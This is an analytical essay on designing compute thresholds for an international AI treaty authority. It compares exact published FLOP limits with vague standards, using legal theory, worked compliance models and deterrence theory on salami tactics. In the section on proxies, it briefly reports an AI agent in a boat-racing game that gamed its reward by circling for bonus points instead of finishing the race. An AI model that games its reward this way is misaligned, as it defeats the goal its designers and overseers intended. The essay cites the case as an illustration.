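# Exact Published Thresholds or Vague Standards for a Global AI Enforcement Authority

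## The proposed authority and the choice between exact and open-ended prohibitions

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to stop dangerous AI development. Such an agreement needs an enforcement authority, meaning a single international body with the power to detect and halt prohibited development. The authority needs a text that defines what governments and companies may not do. Drafters can publish an exact limit, such as a maximum amount of computation for training one AI system, or they can forbid unreasonably dangerous development in general terms and leave the authority to decide, case by case, what that covers. An exact published limit makes clear to everyone what is prohibited, but it also shows them how close they can come without breaking the rule. General terms are harder to work around, but they give a good deal of power to whoever interprets them.

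In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft international agreement to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI). By ASI, MIRI means an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states. A companion essay, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, explains the draft's limits on training. These are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the steps of arithmetic that computer chips perform while training a model. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it in advance, wait for approval and accept monitoring.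 Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using larger existing models, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to them.

Under a separate hardware limit, owners must register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, and must keep it where inspectors can reach it. A later version of the draft counts memory as well as speed. On MIRI's fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a group that stays under the hardware limit can train small models but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

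Unlike its limits on training runs, the draft's restrictions on research are open-ended. It restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, including training improvements that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to get there. It doesn't quantify "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically". A company can calculate whether a planned training run is lawful, but a researcher who finds a way to train the same model with a fifth less computation has to ask the coalition's Research Controls division. The division would sort restricted work into controlled and prohibited categories, and could move the boundary later.

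*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a wider research clause. The clause covers any change to frontier methods that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development", along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It prohibits much more, but it is clearer in one respect, because the researcher with the 20 percent saving knows that it applies. A drafter can therefore make a prohibition less vague by making it broader.

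### Rules, standards and proxies

Legal theorists call exact commands rules and open-ended ones standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65-mile-per-hour speed limit as an example of a rule. Anyone who drives faster than 65 breaks the law, regardless of other circumstances. A law that only told drivers to go at a reasonable speed would be a standard, and someone would have to decide, usually afterwards, whether a driver's speed was reasonable for the weather, traffic and road.

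In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterward. Kaplow observes that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to follow and apply, because each person has to guess what a future judge will think and the judge then has to work it out. MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP is a rule in this sense. Its research clause reads like a standard, although it would behave more like a rule wherever the Research Controls division settled a question before the researcher began work.

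A threshold, or bright line, is the number at which a rule starts to apply. MIRI's threshold applies to a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless conduct, as a limit of 10^24 FLOP would if it stopped a large but narrow medical model. MIRI's draft lets the coalition grant exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses harmful conduct, such as a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that reaches a dangerous level through an unusually good algorithm. Near-threshold conduct takes advantage of under-inclusion. A developer keeps its work just below the limit, at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP for instance, and still does most of what the rule was meant to prevent.

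MIRI clearly anticipated some of this. The draft counts FLOP either in a standard 16-bit format or as the raw total, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot shrink the count by changing the format. It also forbids owners to break up a cluster to escape registration, and it restricts research into training methods designed to evade the limits. These last two provisions depend on purpose, which instruments cannot measure.

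### Why a compute number, and why that one

MIRI would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can measure a system's capabilities until it has been trained, and MIRI argues that it may then be too late to contain the system. A developer can estimate training compute before starting, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the figure. Training compute also correlates roughly with capability and cost. MIRI acknowledges that better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model from fewer operations, that the effect of computation after the first stage of training is much less well understood, and that the counting method still has ambiguities.

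These reasons favour having a number but don't show what it should be, and nobody knows how high is too high. To derive it, a negotiator would start from scaling laws, the regular relationship between training compute and how well a model predicts text. The negotiator would then have to link prediction to performance on some test, and test performance to a real ability to cause harm. MIRI regards these later steps as notoriously difficult. The first step is also unreliable, because scaling laws hold algorithms and data quality fixed while both are improving quickly.

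MIRI describes the 10^24 FLOP limit as a gamble that this much computation, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is too little to produce ASI. It deliberately set the limit below the computation used for models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), neither of which it considered dangerous in the relevant sense. It compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake. This is a reasonable argument for a low limit, but not for 10^24 in particular, since it would support 10^23 equally well.

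A fixed limit also permits more capable models over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. It imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. On the slower estimate, a training run at the limit would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote, which is roughly the level of the models it had meant to stay below. The draft therefore includes research restrictions to slow this change and a procedure for revising the published number. In an emergency, the coalition's director-general could revise it immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the governing council's approval.

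Other drafters have made very different guesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four name no compute limit, but they are mainly about verification methods and leave the limit for others to set. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of a preference for vague limits. The remaining four are MIRI's draft, a proposal for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

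| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Computing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to a little over six years of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A new model the size of gpt-oss-120B would be illegal under MIRI's draft, while under *A Narrow Path* or *Keep the Future Human* its total training compute would not require a licence. All four groups want to prevent roughly the same catastrophe, so the spread suggests that the danger itself does little to determine the threshold.

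An exact limit can also be hard to enforce, because two governments might agree on what it means and still have no way to settle whether one of them is breaking it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could find most facilities with the capacity of 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them. Detection gets much harder below that size, and a facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. MIRI's registration limit is 16, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of that size reliably.

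### Precision and publicity

Arguments about bright lines tend to conflate several choices. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates two of them, as Kaplow had already done in *Rules Versus Standards*: how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, and whether that detail is decided before or after people act. Neither choice determines whether anyone outside the authority can learn the law's content.

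How precise a prohibition is and whether it is public are separate matters. The authority might announce a ban on "dangerous training" while secretly instructing its inspectors to intervene at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Speed limits are a milder example when police write tickets only above an undisclosed speed somewhat higher than the posted one. MIRI's research clause is public but so vague that few people could apply it with confidence. The 10^24 limit is both precise and public, while a prohibition based on officials' unstated judgement would be neither.

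Separating publication from exactness clarifies each complaint. People who fear that developers will go right up to the 10^24 limit object mostly to its publication, and a secret number would meet that objection without giving officials any more latitude. The fear of arbitrary punishment is an objection to letting officials decide what the rule means as they go. A secret number helps a little here because it binds the inspectors, but outsiders cannot check that the inspectors obey it. The number would also be hard to keep secret, because every run the authority stopped or allowed would reveal something about it, and a few well-informed developers comparing notes might work it out fairly soon.

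Restricting research raises a further difficulty, because an exact public list of forbidden algorithmic ideas would show potential violators which ideas were worth pursuing. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on their manufacture by default and let a commission release whatever it judged harmless.

### What is different about a global authority

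The case against an exact published limit is strongest when the number is a proxy and the people subject to it are clever. A ban at 10^24 FLOP gives every laboratory a reason to invest in whatever the limit doesn't measure, such as getting more capability from each operation, and that progress makes 10^24 unsafe. A government could also advance in steps that are each too small to be worth a confrontation, which deterrence theorists call salami tactics. Everyone involved could do this while truthfully claiming to comply.

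Officials could, however, abuse vague words like "materially". MIRI's draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, for sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, on "credible evidence" and where "necessary and proportionate". A government could use such loose terms to cripple a rival's industry or to excuse an ally's. Researchers doing harmless work would avoid anything that might later look suspicious. A state under attack would have no agreed test for showing that it had complied, and other countries would have trouble telling enforcement from aggression. MIRI itself argues that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language.

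National legal systems face both problems, but a global authority might face them while dealing with only a handful of governments and companies. It could then consult each one and clarify a vague standard in advance, but each would also have the staff to search a published threshold for gaps. The number of parties depends on the threshold. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, which many firms and universities could afford. A limit of 10^27 would affect far fewer.

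A company that finds one country's law too vague or too strict can often move to another, and legislators can see how neighbouring countries handle the same problem. Under a worldwide ban, a mistaken prohibition would apply to everyone, and legislators would have no other regime to compare it with. Under MIRI's draft, even a government that withdrew would have to give up its large AI clusters, and it would remain open to attack if it then pursued ASI.

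There might be no court above the authority. In MIRI's draft, the governing council rules on violations and reviews any use of force. It begins with two members, the United States and China, and its active decisions need the consent of both, so on a plain reading neither could be found in breach without its own vote. The draft from If Anyone Builds It has a council of fifteen that decides most matters by majority, which removes that veto but still provides no outside judge. Domestic courts gradually settle the meaning of a vague statute through their decisions, but here the body that benefits from the vagueness would be the one resolving it.

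Finally, the harm may be irreversible. A traffic court can define reasonable speed after a crash because there will be other drivers and other crashes. If MIRI is right about ASI, an authority that waits to judge the finished system may not get a second case, and a threshold set too high could not be corrected afterwards either. The draft therefore calls for open-ended judgement before and during a training run rather than after it. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing, and the coalition may pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The If Anyone Builds It draft is more lenient towards applicants, since thirty days without a response from the agency counts as consent unless the agency asks for more time. Under both drafts, a developer would learn whether a run is allowed before completing it, but could not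 work out the answer from the text alone.

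## Economic models of exact rules, vague standards and conduct at the limit

Whether drafters should settle a question in advance depends partly on how often it will come up. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow weighs the extra work of writing a rule against the extra work of applying a standard. Suppose fixing an exact training limit takes 100 more units of expert work than writing "no unreasonably dangerous training", but each later case takes 2 fewer units under the rule. The rule makes up for the extra drafting work after 100 ÷ 2 = 50 cases. If fewer than 50 arise, the standard takes less work overall.

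Applying the law has costs outside trials too. A developer that pays lawyers to assess a planned training run bears them even if it then drops the plan. Drivers apply the law millions of times a day in much the same situations, so an exact speed limit soon saves more effort than it took to draft. A drafter writing exact rules for rare and varied conduct would spend effort on situations that never occur.

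Very large training runs seem to be rare. If an exact limit saves 2 units per case, it needs fifty cases to break even. A ban at 10^27 FLOP that affected five planned runs a year would take ten years to get there, and better algorithms would have made the number obsolete long before then. A lower limit breaks even sooner because it affects many more developers. The saving per case matters as much as the number of cases, and it could be large here, since judging whether one proposed run is unreasonably dangerous might occupy specialists for months and set two governments against each other. If an exact limit saved 25 units per case instead of 2, four cases would justify it.

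The drafting cost is harder to estimate. Kaplow's drafter spends the 100 units finding out what the law ought to require. Writing "10^24 FLOP" costs nothing, but perhaps nobody can establish that 10^24 is safe, however much they spend. MIRI, which calls its number a gamble, has written a rule at little cost but without most of the information that would make it a good one. Even where the stakes are only financial, finding a number can take years. Raskolnikov recounts in *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) that American officials needed ten years and three attempts to interpret one phrase in a tax law on companies that move abroad. The law exempted companies with "substantial business activities" in their new country. Officials began with a list of factors and a safe harbour (a precisely described zone of lawful conduct), then kept a list of factors without explanation, and finally required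 25 percent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in that country.

A vague standard lets the authority decide later which conduct is allowed, which helps if it will know more by then. Each decision it publishes then makes it easier for the next developer to work out what the standard requires.

Kaplow's comparison treats precision mainly as a matter of cost, while Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides it into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if following it produces the behaviour the rulemaker wanted. Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. "Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday" is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots and leaves some sick ones flying. Banning pilots who pose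 an unreasonable risk is more congruent, but nobody can be sure whom the ban covers. Long tables of age, blood pressure, eyesight and experience might be both transparent and congruent, but very laborious to use.

The 10^24 limit resembles the birthday rule. A developer can apply it with a calculation, but its congruence is poor and gets worse each year. A longer formula covering data quality and algorithms would track danger better, but no one knows how to write one, and inspectors would have to measure all those things. Making a rule more detailed can therefore improve its congruence while making it less accessible, so an authority that asks only for "more precision" leaves it unclear which of the two it wants.

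### Developers facing a published limit

The analysis so far doesn't account for what developers do once they know the limit. In an invented example, a developer chooses an amount of compute, x, and gains 2kx − x² from using it, where k measures its ambition. An extra unit of compute is worth 2k − 2x, which falls to zero when x reaches k. With no law, the developer therefore uses k units and gains k². If one unit is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit is 5 units.

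The authority now publishes a limit of 5 and imposes a fixed sanction worth 60 on anyone who exceeds it. A developer that would prefer to go further gains 10k − 25 by stopping at 5, so it gives up k² − (10k − 25) = (k − 5)². Stopping is worthwhile if this loss is smaller than 60, which means k is below 5 + √60, about 12.7.

Every developer with k between 5 and about 12.7 therefore stops at exactly 5. Developers with a lower k never reach the limit, while those with a higher k break it and use their full k, because the sanction is the same at 6 units as at 16. Economists call this clustering at the limit "bunching", and researchers can look for it in tax and merger records.

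Bunching doesn't show that the limit has failed, since a developer with k = 12 has still cut its run by more than half. The authority should worry if a 5-unit run is already dangerous, or if the developer can get what it wanted in some other way.

The example also assumes that inspectors catch every violation. A developer with k = 10 loses 25 by stopping at 5, so it obeys only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by 60, exceeds 25. Once that chance drops below about 42 percent, the developer doubles its compute to 10 rather than going slightly over the limit. This seriously weakens a published limit on clusters small enough to hide, such as those Koopmanschap and Barten thought inspectors would struggle to find.

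### Hiding the limit from the same developer

Suppose the true limit is still 5, but the developer with k = 10 no longer knows this and believes the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 3 and 7. The developer's gain from x units is 20x − x².

The developer runs no risk if it uses up to 3 units of compute. Between 3 and 7 units, the chance that it has crossed the limit is (x − 3)/4, so the expected sanction is 60 × (x − 3)/4, or 15x − 45. Subtracting this from the gain leaves 5x − x² + 45, which falls throughout the range, from 51 at 3 units to 31 at 7. Past 7 units the sanction is certain, and the developer does best by using 10 units and keeping 100 − 60 = 40. It therefore stops at 3 units, giving up two units of lawful compute and 24 of the 75 it would have gained at a published limit of 5.

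Now suppose the developer knows even less and believes the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If it uses x units, the chance that it has crossed the limit is x/10, the expected sanction is 6x, and its expected gain is 14x − x². The expected gain is highest at x = 7, where it is 49, compared with 40 if the developer uses all 10 units. The developer therefore uses 7 units and breaks a law it would have obeyed if it had known the limit.

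The difference comes from how much the developer can reduce its chance of a sanction by holding back. At 5 units, one more unit is worth about 10 to the developer. If it thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 7, that unit raises the chance of a sanction by 25 percentage points, an expected loss of 15, so the developer does better to hold back. If it thinks the limit could equally be anywhere between 0 and 10, the unit raises the chance by only 10 points, an expected loss of 6, which is less than the unit is worth.

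| Where the developer thinks the limit is | Compute used | Chance of sanction it expects | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 5 | 0% | 75 |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 0% | 64 |
| 3 to 7 | 3 | 0% | 51 |
| 2 to 8 | 5 | 50% | 45 |
| 1 to 9 | 6.25 | 66% | 47 |
| 0 to 10 | 7 | 70% | 49 |

Calfee and Craswell derived the general result in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, and published the argument in a journal the following year. Uncertainty gives an offender some chance of escaping punishment, which weakens deterrence. But because more caution improves the odds of escaping punishment, uncertainty can also push people to do less than the law permits. Modest uncertainty tends to over-deter, and a great deal of it can under-deter. Both effects can occur even when errors are unbiased, as in the table, where every range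 is centred on the true limit. An exact limit can produce the same effects if inspectors measure badly. A developer that fears its 9 × 10^23 FLOP run will be recorded as 1.1 × 10^24 will leave a margin, even though it knows exactly where the limit is.

An authority considering deliberate vagueness would need to know which row of the table described its situation, but it can't observe what developers believe. Calfee and Craswell noted that very little was known about how changing a legal standard alters the spread of outcomes people expect. This lack of knowledge seems to be a bigger obstacle than the algebra. If the authority made its standard slightly too vague, it could make developers reckless when it meant to make them cautious.

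Raskolnikov argues that the ambiguity largely disappears if one judges conduct by how likely an authority is to find it lawful, rather than by comparing it with an ideal level. In simulations, including a re-run of Craswell and Calfee's, greater certainty generally raised that likelihood. The table fits this pattern, since the expected chance of a sanction never falls as the range widens. But at 3 units and at 5 units under a published limit, the developer is equally sure of being lawful, although it has given up much more in one case, and Raskolnikov's measure doesn't include that loss. The basic model also assumes that a violator loses only the benefit it sought, which is a much milder penalty than having its data centre destroyed.

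Beliefs about a vague law also change over time. Raskolnikov describes lawyers converging on a shared reading while their clients press them to approve ever cheaper ways of complying. If lawyers at a few laboratories persuaded each other that the limit lay between 6 and 10 instead of between 3 and 7, the developer in the example would move from 3 units to 6. Raskolnikov suggests that a regulator can counter this by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still unclear.

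Developers may prefer a strict published limit to a vague one. With a published limit of 3, the developer with k = 10 would gain 51, slightly more than the 49 it expects when the limit could be anywhere from 0 to 10. The authority would also benefit, because the developer would use 3 units instead of 7. Baker and Raskolnikov explain why firms may prefer clarity in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. A firm that has already chosen its best level of compliance gains little by adjusting it when the law becomes vaguer, but the higher chance of disapproval harms it directly. They find it unsurprising that large companies lobby for clear rules even when those rules are less favourable. A summary under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog links the harm to targeted enforcement, where bigger departures from the law are more likely to draw a response. An authority with few inspectors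 would presumably target its enforcement in this way.

### What happens when developers differ

The developer in these calculations has k = 10. With others in the picture, vagueness has one advantage and some drawbacks.

*Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) describes the advantage of an uncertain standard. When everyone knows the standard, people in very different circumstances all do the same thing, because liability stops abruptly at that point. Uncertainty removes the abrupt cutoff, so people's conduct varies with how burdensome restraint is for them. If developers believe the limit lies between 0 and 10 units of compute, one with k = 6 uses 3 units, one with k = 8 uses 5 and one with k = 10 uses 7, so those who value compute more (a higher k) use more of it. In ordinary accident law, this can be more efficient than holding everyone to a single level.

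A vague standard is less attractive if one run can cause a catastrophe. The authority then cares more about the most dangerous developer than the average one, and a run of 7 units may do harm that other developers' caution cannot offset. Harmless developers also lose under a vague standard. A developer with k = 4 stays within a published limit of 5, but under the widest uncertainty it cuts its run to 1 unit, and its gain falls from 16 to 7 even if the authority never punishes it.

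Although secrecy makes a moderately ambitious developer in this example more careful, it may lead the most ambitious developers to stop restraining themselves altogether. A developer with k = 12 obeys a published limit of 5, because stopping there is worth 95 to it, compared with 84 for ignoring the law and taking the sanction. If it thinks the limit lies between 3 and 7, its best cautious choice is worth only about 65, so it uses all 12 units.

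Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add that people rationally guess what a vague standard requires partly from their own situation. Someone who finds it easy to take precautions will assume that the law requires many of them. This is useful in their model of accidents, because people who find care difficult ought to take less of it. Among AI developers, it could mean that a laboratory used to enormous training runs considers them reasonable while a university department doesn't. The laboratory that most worries the authority would then read the law most loosely.

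Advance approval changes some of these effects. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci cite Baker and Raskolnikov's result that more uncertainty can benefit an applicant if the regulator is more likely to approve projects that seem to exceed the requirement by a wide margin. The approval procedure in MIRI's draft also gives developers less reason to abandon a harmless project out of fear, though they still have to prepare an application without knowing what will pass.

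### The size and shape of the sanction

These results depend heavily on the sanction of 60. Under a published limit, a heavier sanction mostly helps. At 200, developers with k up to about 19 would stop at 5, and nobody below the limit would have to change anything. Under a vague standard, a heavier sanction also deters lawful conduct. If the limit could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the sanction is 200, each unit adds 20 to the expected penalty. That is as much as even the first unit is worth to the developer with k = 10, who would therefore use no compute. Attaching a sanction as severe as the military strikes in MIRI's draft to loosely worded prohibitions could suppress far more research than the drafters intended. A drafter who regards nearly all frontier research as dangerous might accept that, but a broad and clear ban would be a more honest way to achieve it.

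The usual advice for laws that punish only some offenders is to set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so that a violator caught half the time pays double. Calfee and Craswell show why this can go wrong when the law is vague. How well a fixed fine deters each further step depends on how much that step raises the chance of punishment. If an extra unit at 5 does harm worth 10 and raises the chance of a sanction by 10 percentage points, the right fine is 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. If the limit is believed to lie between 3 and 7, the extra unit raises the chance by 25 points, and the same formula gives 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40. But a fine of 40 fails for the developer with k = 10, because the formula compares small changes in conduct and can miss a decision to ignore the law entirely. The developer can expect 55 if it stops at 5, but it keeps 60 if it uses all 10 units and pays the fine.

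Suppose instead that the penalty starts near zero and grows with the violation, with the authority charging 10 for each unit above the limit. If the limit is public, the developer with k = 10 still stops at 5. If the developer believes the limit lies between 3 and 7, it uses about 6.1 units, and if it believes the limit lies between 0 and 10, it uses about 6.7. It no longer has a reason to stay far below the limit, because a small violation brings only a small penalty. Calfee and Craswell prove more generally that vagueness always leads to under-compliance when damages cover only the excess harm. Over-caution therefore depends on a sudden jump in punishment at the limit, as when an authority shuts down a whole data centre over a small excess.

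The calculations assume risk neutrality, treating a 50 percent chance of losing 60 as equivalent to losing 30 for certain. Someone who dislikes gambles will give up more to avoid one, and Calfee and Craswell show that this aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply when violators owe the full harm they cause. In the widest case above, a developer that treated a sanction of 60 as if it were 100 would use 5 units instead of 7, and one that treated it as if it were 40 would use 8. A large company with diversified shareholders might be close to risk-neutral. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may accept risks that no company would, and it probably also has a very high k.

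### When to keep people guessing about enforcement

An authority can publish what it forbids and still keep secret where it will check for violations. Edward Lazear (2006) studied this choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Police who can't patrol a whole road may announce which stretches they will watch, and drivers will then slow down only there. If the police keep the stretches secret, drivers risk a fine everywhere, but the risk is smaller than on an announced stretch. Secrecy works better when that smaller risk is still enough to slow drivers down. When it isn't, secrecy deters nobody, and the police should announce the stretches so that drivers slow down at least there.

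Suppose inspectors can watch two of ten data centres, and a prohibited run at any of them is worth 3 to its owner. With a sanction of 20 and a secret schedule, each owner expects to lose 0.2 × 20 = 4, so all ten obey. Announcing the schedule would free eight of them to break the law. If the sanction is only 10, the expected loss under secrecy is 2 and all ten go ahead, whereas an announcement would stop the two being watched. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning easy will study the whole subject if they don't know what the test covers, but those who find it very hard may give up unless the teacher tells them what to study.

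In Lazear's speeding example, the speed limit stays public. An authority that follows his advice can make inspections unpredictable without letting its officials decide afterwards what the law meant. This answers the part of the case for vague standards that rests on developers evading inspectors, but it does not address a developer that openly trains at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below a 10^24 threshold.

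For that developer, the closer parallel is uncertainty about which measurements count. Ederer and colleagues (2018), cited by Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, analysed how hiding the weights on different performance measures can reduce gaming by the person being assessed. An authority might publish a long list of dangerous abilities and keep secret which tests would decide a case. Developers would then have less reason to suppress one tested ability while building up the rest. They would also have to trust that the authority chose the tests before seeing the results, unless it deposited its choice in advance with someone they trusted.

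### Proxies that stop working

The worked example so far assumes that the developer can become more capable only by using more compute, but real developers have other ways. Suppose it can also buy better algorithms, y, where each unit adds as much capability as one unit of compute and costs 4. With no limit, the developer with k = 10 would use 10 units of compute and buy no algorithms. Under a published limit of 5, it uses 5 units of compute and buys algorithms until another unit is worth only 4. This happens when x + y = 8, so it buys 3 units. The inspectors record perfect compliance, although the developer's system is as capable as one produced by an 8-unit run.

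Hiding the compute limit doesn't help. A developer that thinks the limit is between 3 and 7 drops to 3 units of compute and buys 5 of algorithms, which again makes 8. This example exaggerates how far developers can substitute, because algorithms can't replace compute without limit. But uncertain law discourages a substitute only if the uncertainty covers that substitute, which much of the argument for vagueness assumes. A vague ban on dangerous systems might cover better algorithms, but a secret FLOP limit would not.

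*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a legal rule misspecified when it relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race, but it learned to circle through the same bonuses while crashing into other boats. A legislator who bans whatever is easy to measure can get a similarly useless result.

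The article's clearest legal case is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted to control digital copying of music and expected people to do it on digital tape recorders. The Act's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the device fell outside the Act because it copied from a computer. The judges recognised that this would largely destroy the law, but ruled that way because the text was plain. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when its statute on driverless cars defined them so broadly that ordinary models with automatic collision avoidance qualified. The legislature had to replace the statute.

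American export controls on supercomputers are more directly relevant to a FLOP limit. They restricted computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, and the government had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers improved. It rose from 195 in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000 to 85,000. By then buyers could link cheap, unrestricted computers into clusters that were faster than most supercomputers. Because the limit applied to each computer separately, raising it accounted only for faster individual computers, and no other figure would have solved the problem of clusters. The controls nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

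*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that compute thresholds for AI will become outdated in the same way. It notes that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips push more harmless projects over a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay under it, so the rule can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once. The historical cases don't show how often this happens, because they were chosen to illustrate failure and the article does not compare emerging technologies with other fields. In several of the cases, the drafters had wrongly predicted how the technology would develop, as Congress did with tape recorders.

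The article recommends avoiding proxies where possible, reviewing them often, updating them fast and writing the law's purpose into its text. Updating works for a number that has merely gone out of date, and MIRI's draft provides for it. A statement of purpose could cover a developer that replaces compute with algorithms, and so could an anti-avoidance rule, which forbids arrangements made mainly to escape a precise limit. If each unit of algorithms bought for that reason raised the chance of the 60-unit sanction by 10 percentage points, the expected sanction would add 6 to the unit's cost of 4, for a total of 10. A developer already at 5 units of compute would gain only 10 from it, so the incentive to substitute would vanish. A researcher who improved an algorithm for an innocent reason would face the same expected sanction of 6, unless the authority could tell the two cases apart.

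## Small violations and ambiguous threats in deterrence theory

The developers in the worked examples expected a sanction of 60 whenever inspectors caught them. A real authority would have to decide each time whether to impose the sanction, and imposing it could seriously harm its own members. A government that wants to break the ban may therefore use salami tactics, keeping each violation too small to be worth punishing. Deterrence theorists have studied this problem since the early Cold War.

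The best-known account of small violations is in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his bare feet in the water, then stands up, pointing out that no more of him is wet than before. He then wades a little deeper each time, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the name "salami tactics" to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut away one slice of their own party after another.

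Unlike the child, states can pretend that a small trespass was an accident. In Schelling's examples, one side stops a convoy or flies over a border. If it meets resistance, it says that somebody acted without orders. Otherwise, it repeats the act on a larger scale and treats the first as a precedent.

Suppose a government trains a model with 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP under a ban at 10^24, and explains that its engineers misjudged the length of the run. Punishing it would do the authority's members 20 units of harm, through lost trade and the risk of retaliation, while the extra danger from a run 5 percent over the limit does them only 2, so they let it pass. The next run is 5 percent bigger again, about 1.10 × 10^24. The same reasoning applies to this and each further increase of 5 percent, so the members never respond. After fifteen steps the runs have passed 2 × 10^24 and the members have accepted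 30 units of harm, more than they would have suffered by punishing the first violation. After forty-eight steps the runs are over ten times the limit.

The members' mistake was to weigh the losses from punishment against the harm from each step separately. If punishing the first violation would have prevented the other fourteen, they would have accepted a loss of 20 to avoid a loss of 30. But they would have had to know that more steps were coming, and the violator has every reason to promise that this one is the last. Maass's model includes five conditions that make salami tactics attractive, among them retaliation that would harm whoever carries it out, a low chance that anyone will reverse the gain, and an ability to calm fears of further advances. A compute ban could easily meet all three. Nobody would lightly bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, and bombing it wouldn't undo a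 training run if the government had already copied the finished model elsewhere.

### What an exact line reveals and what it seems to permit

An exact limit helps most at the first step. Under a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" training, the members would have to argue about whether a run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP was dangerous at all. With a published number, everyone who trusts the measurement can see that the run was over the limit, and knows that the others can see it too. This matters when several governments have to agree on a punishment, because the number gives them a focal point, a position they can coordinate on without negotiating it first.

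A threshold is also hard to replace once it has been given up. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then trying to convince it that American forces would fight at the Mississippi. The river is a slightly more plausible line than any other nearby, but the Soviets would have little reason to believe the United States would defend it. An authority that gave up 10^24 would have a similar problem, since there is no obvious line to defend before 10^25. This is a good reason to react to the first small violation, even if it does no harm.

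A limit of 10^24 FLOP, however, is a round number rather than a real boundary like a coastline. A run just above it is about as dangerous as a run just below it, so a 5 percent excess would alarm nobody, even though it would be easy to see. The members might well agree that the limit had been a bit too low.

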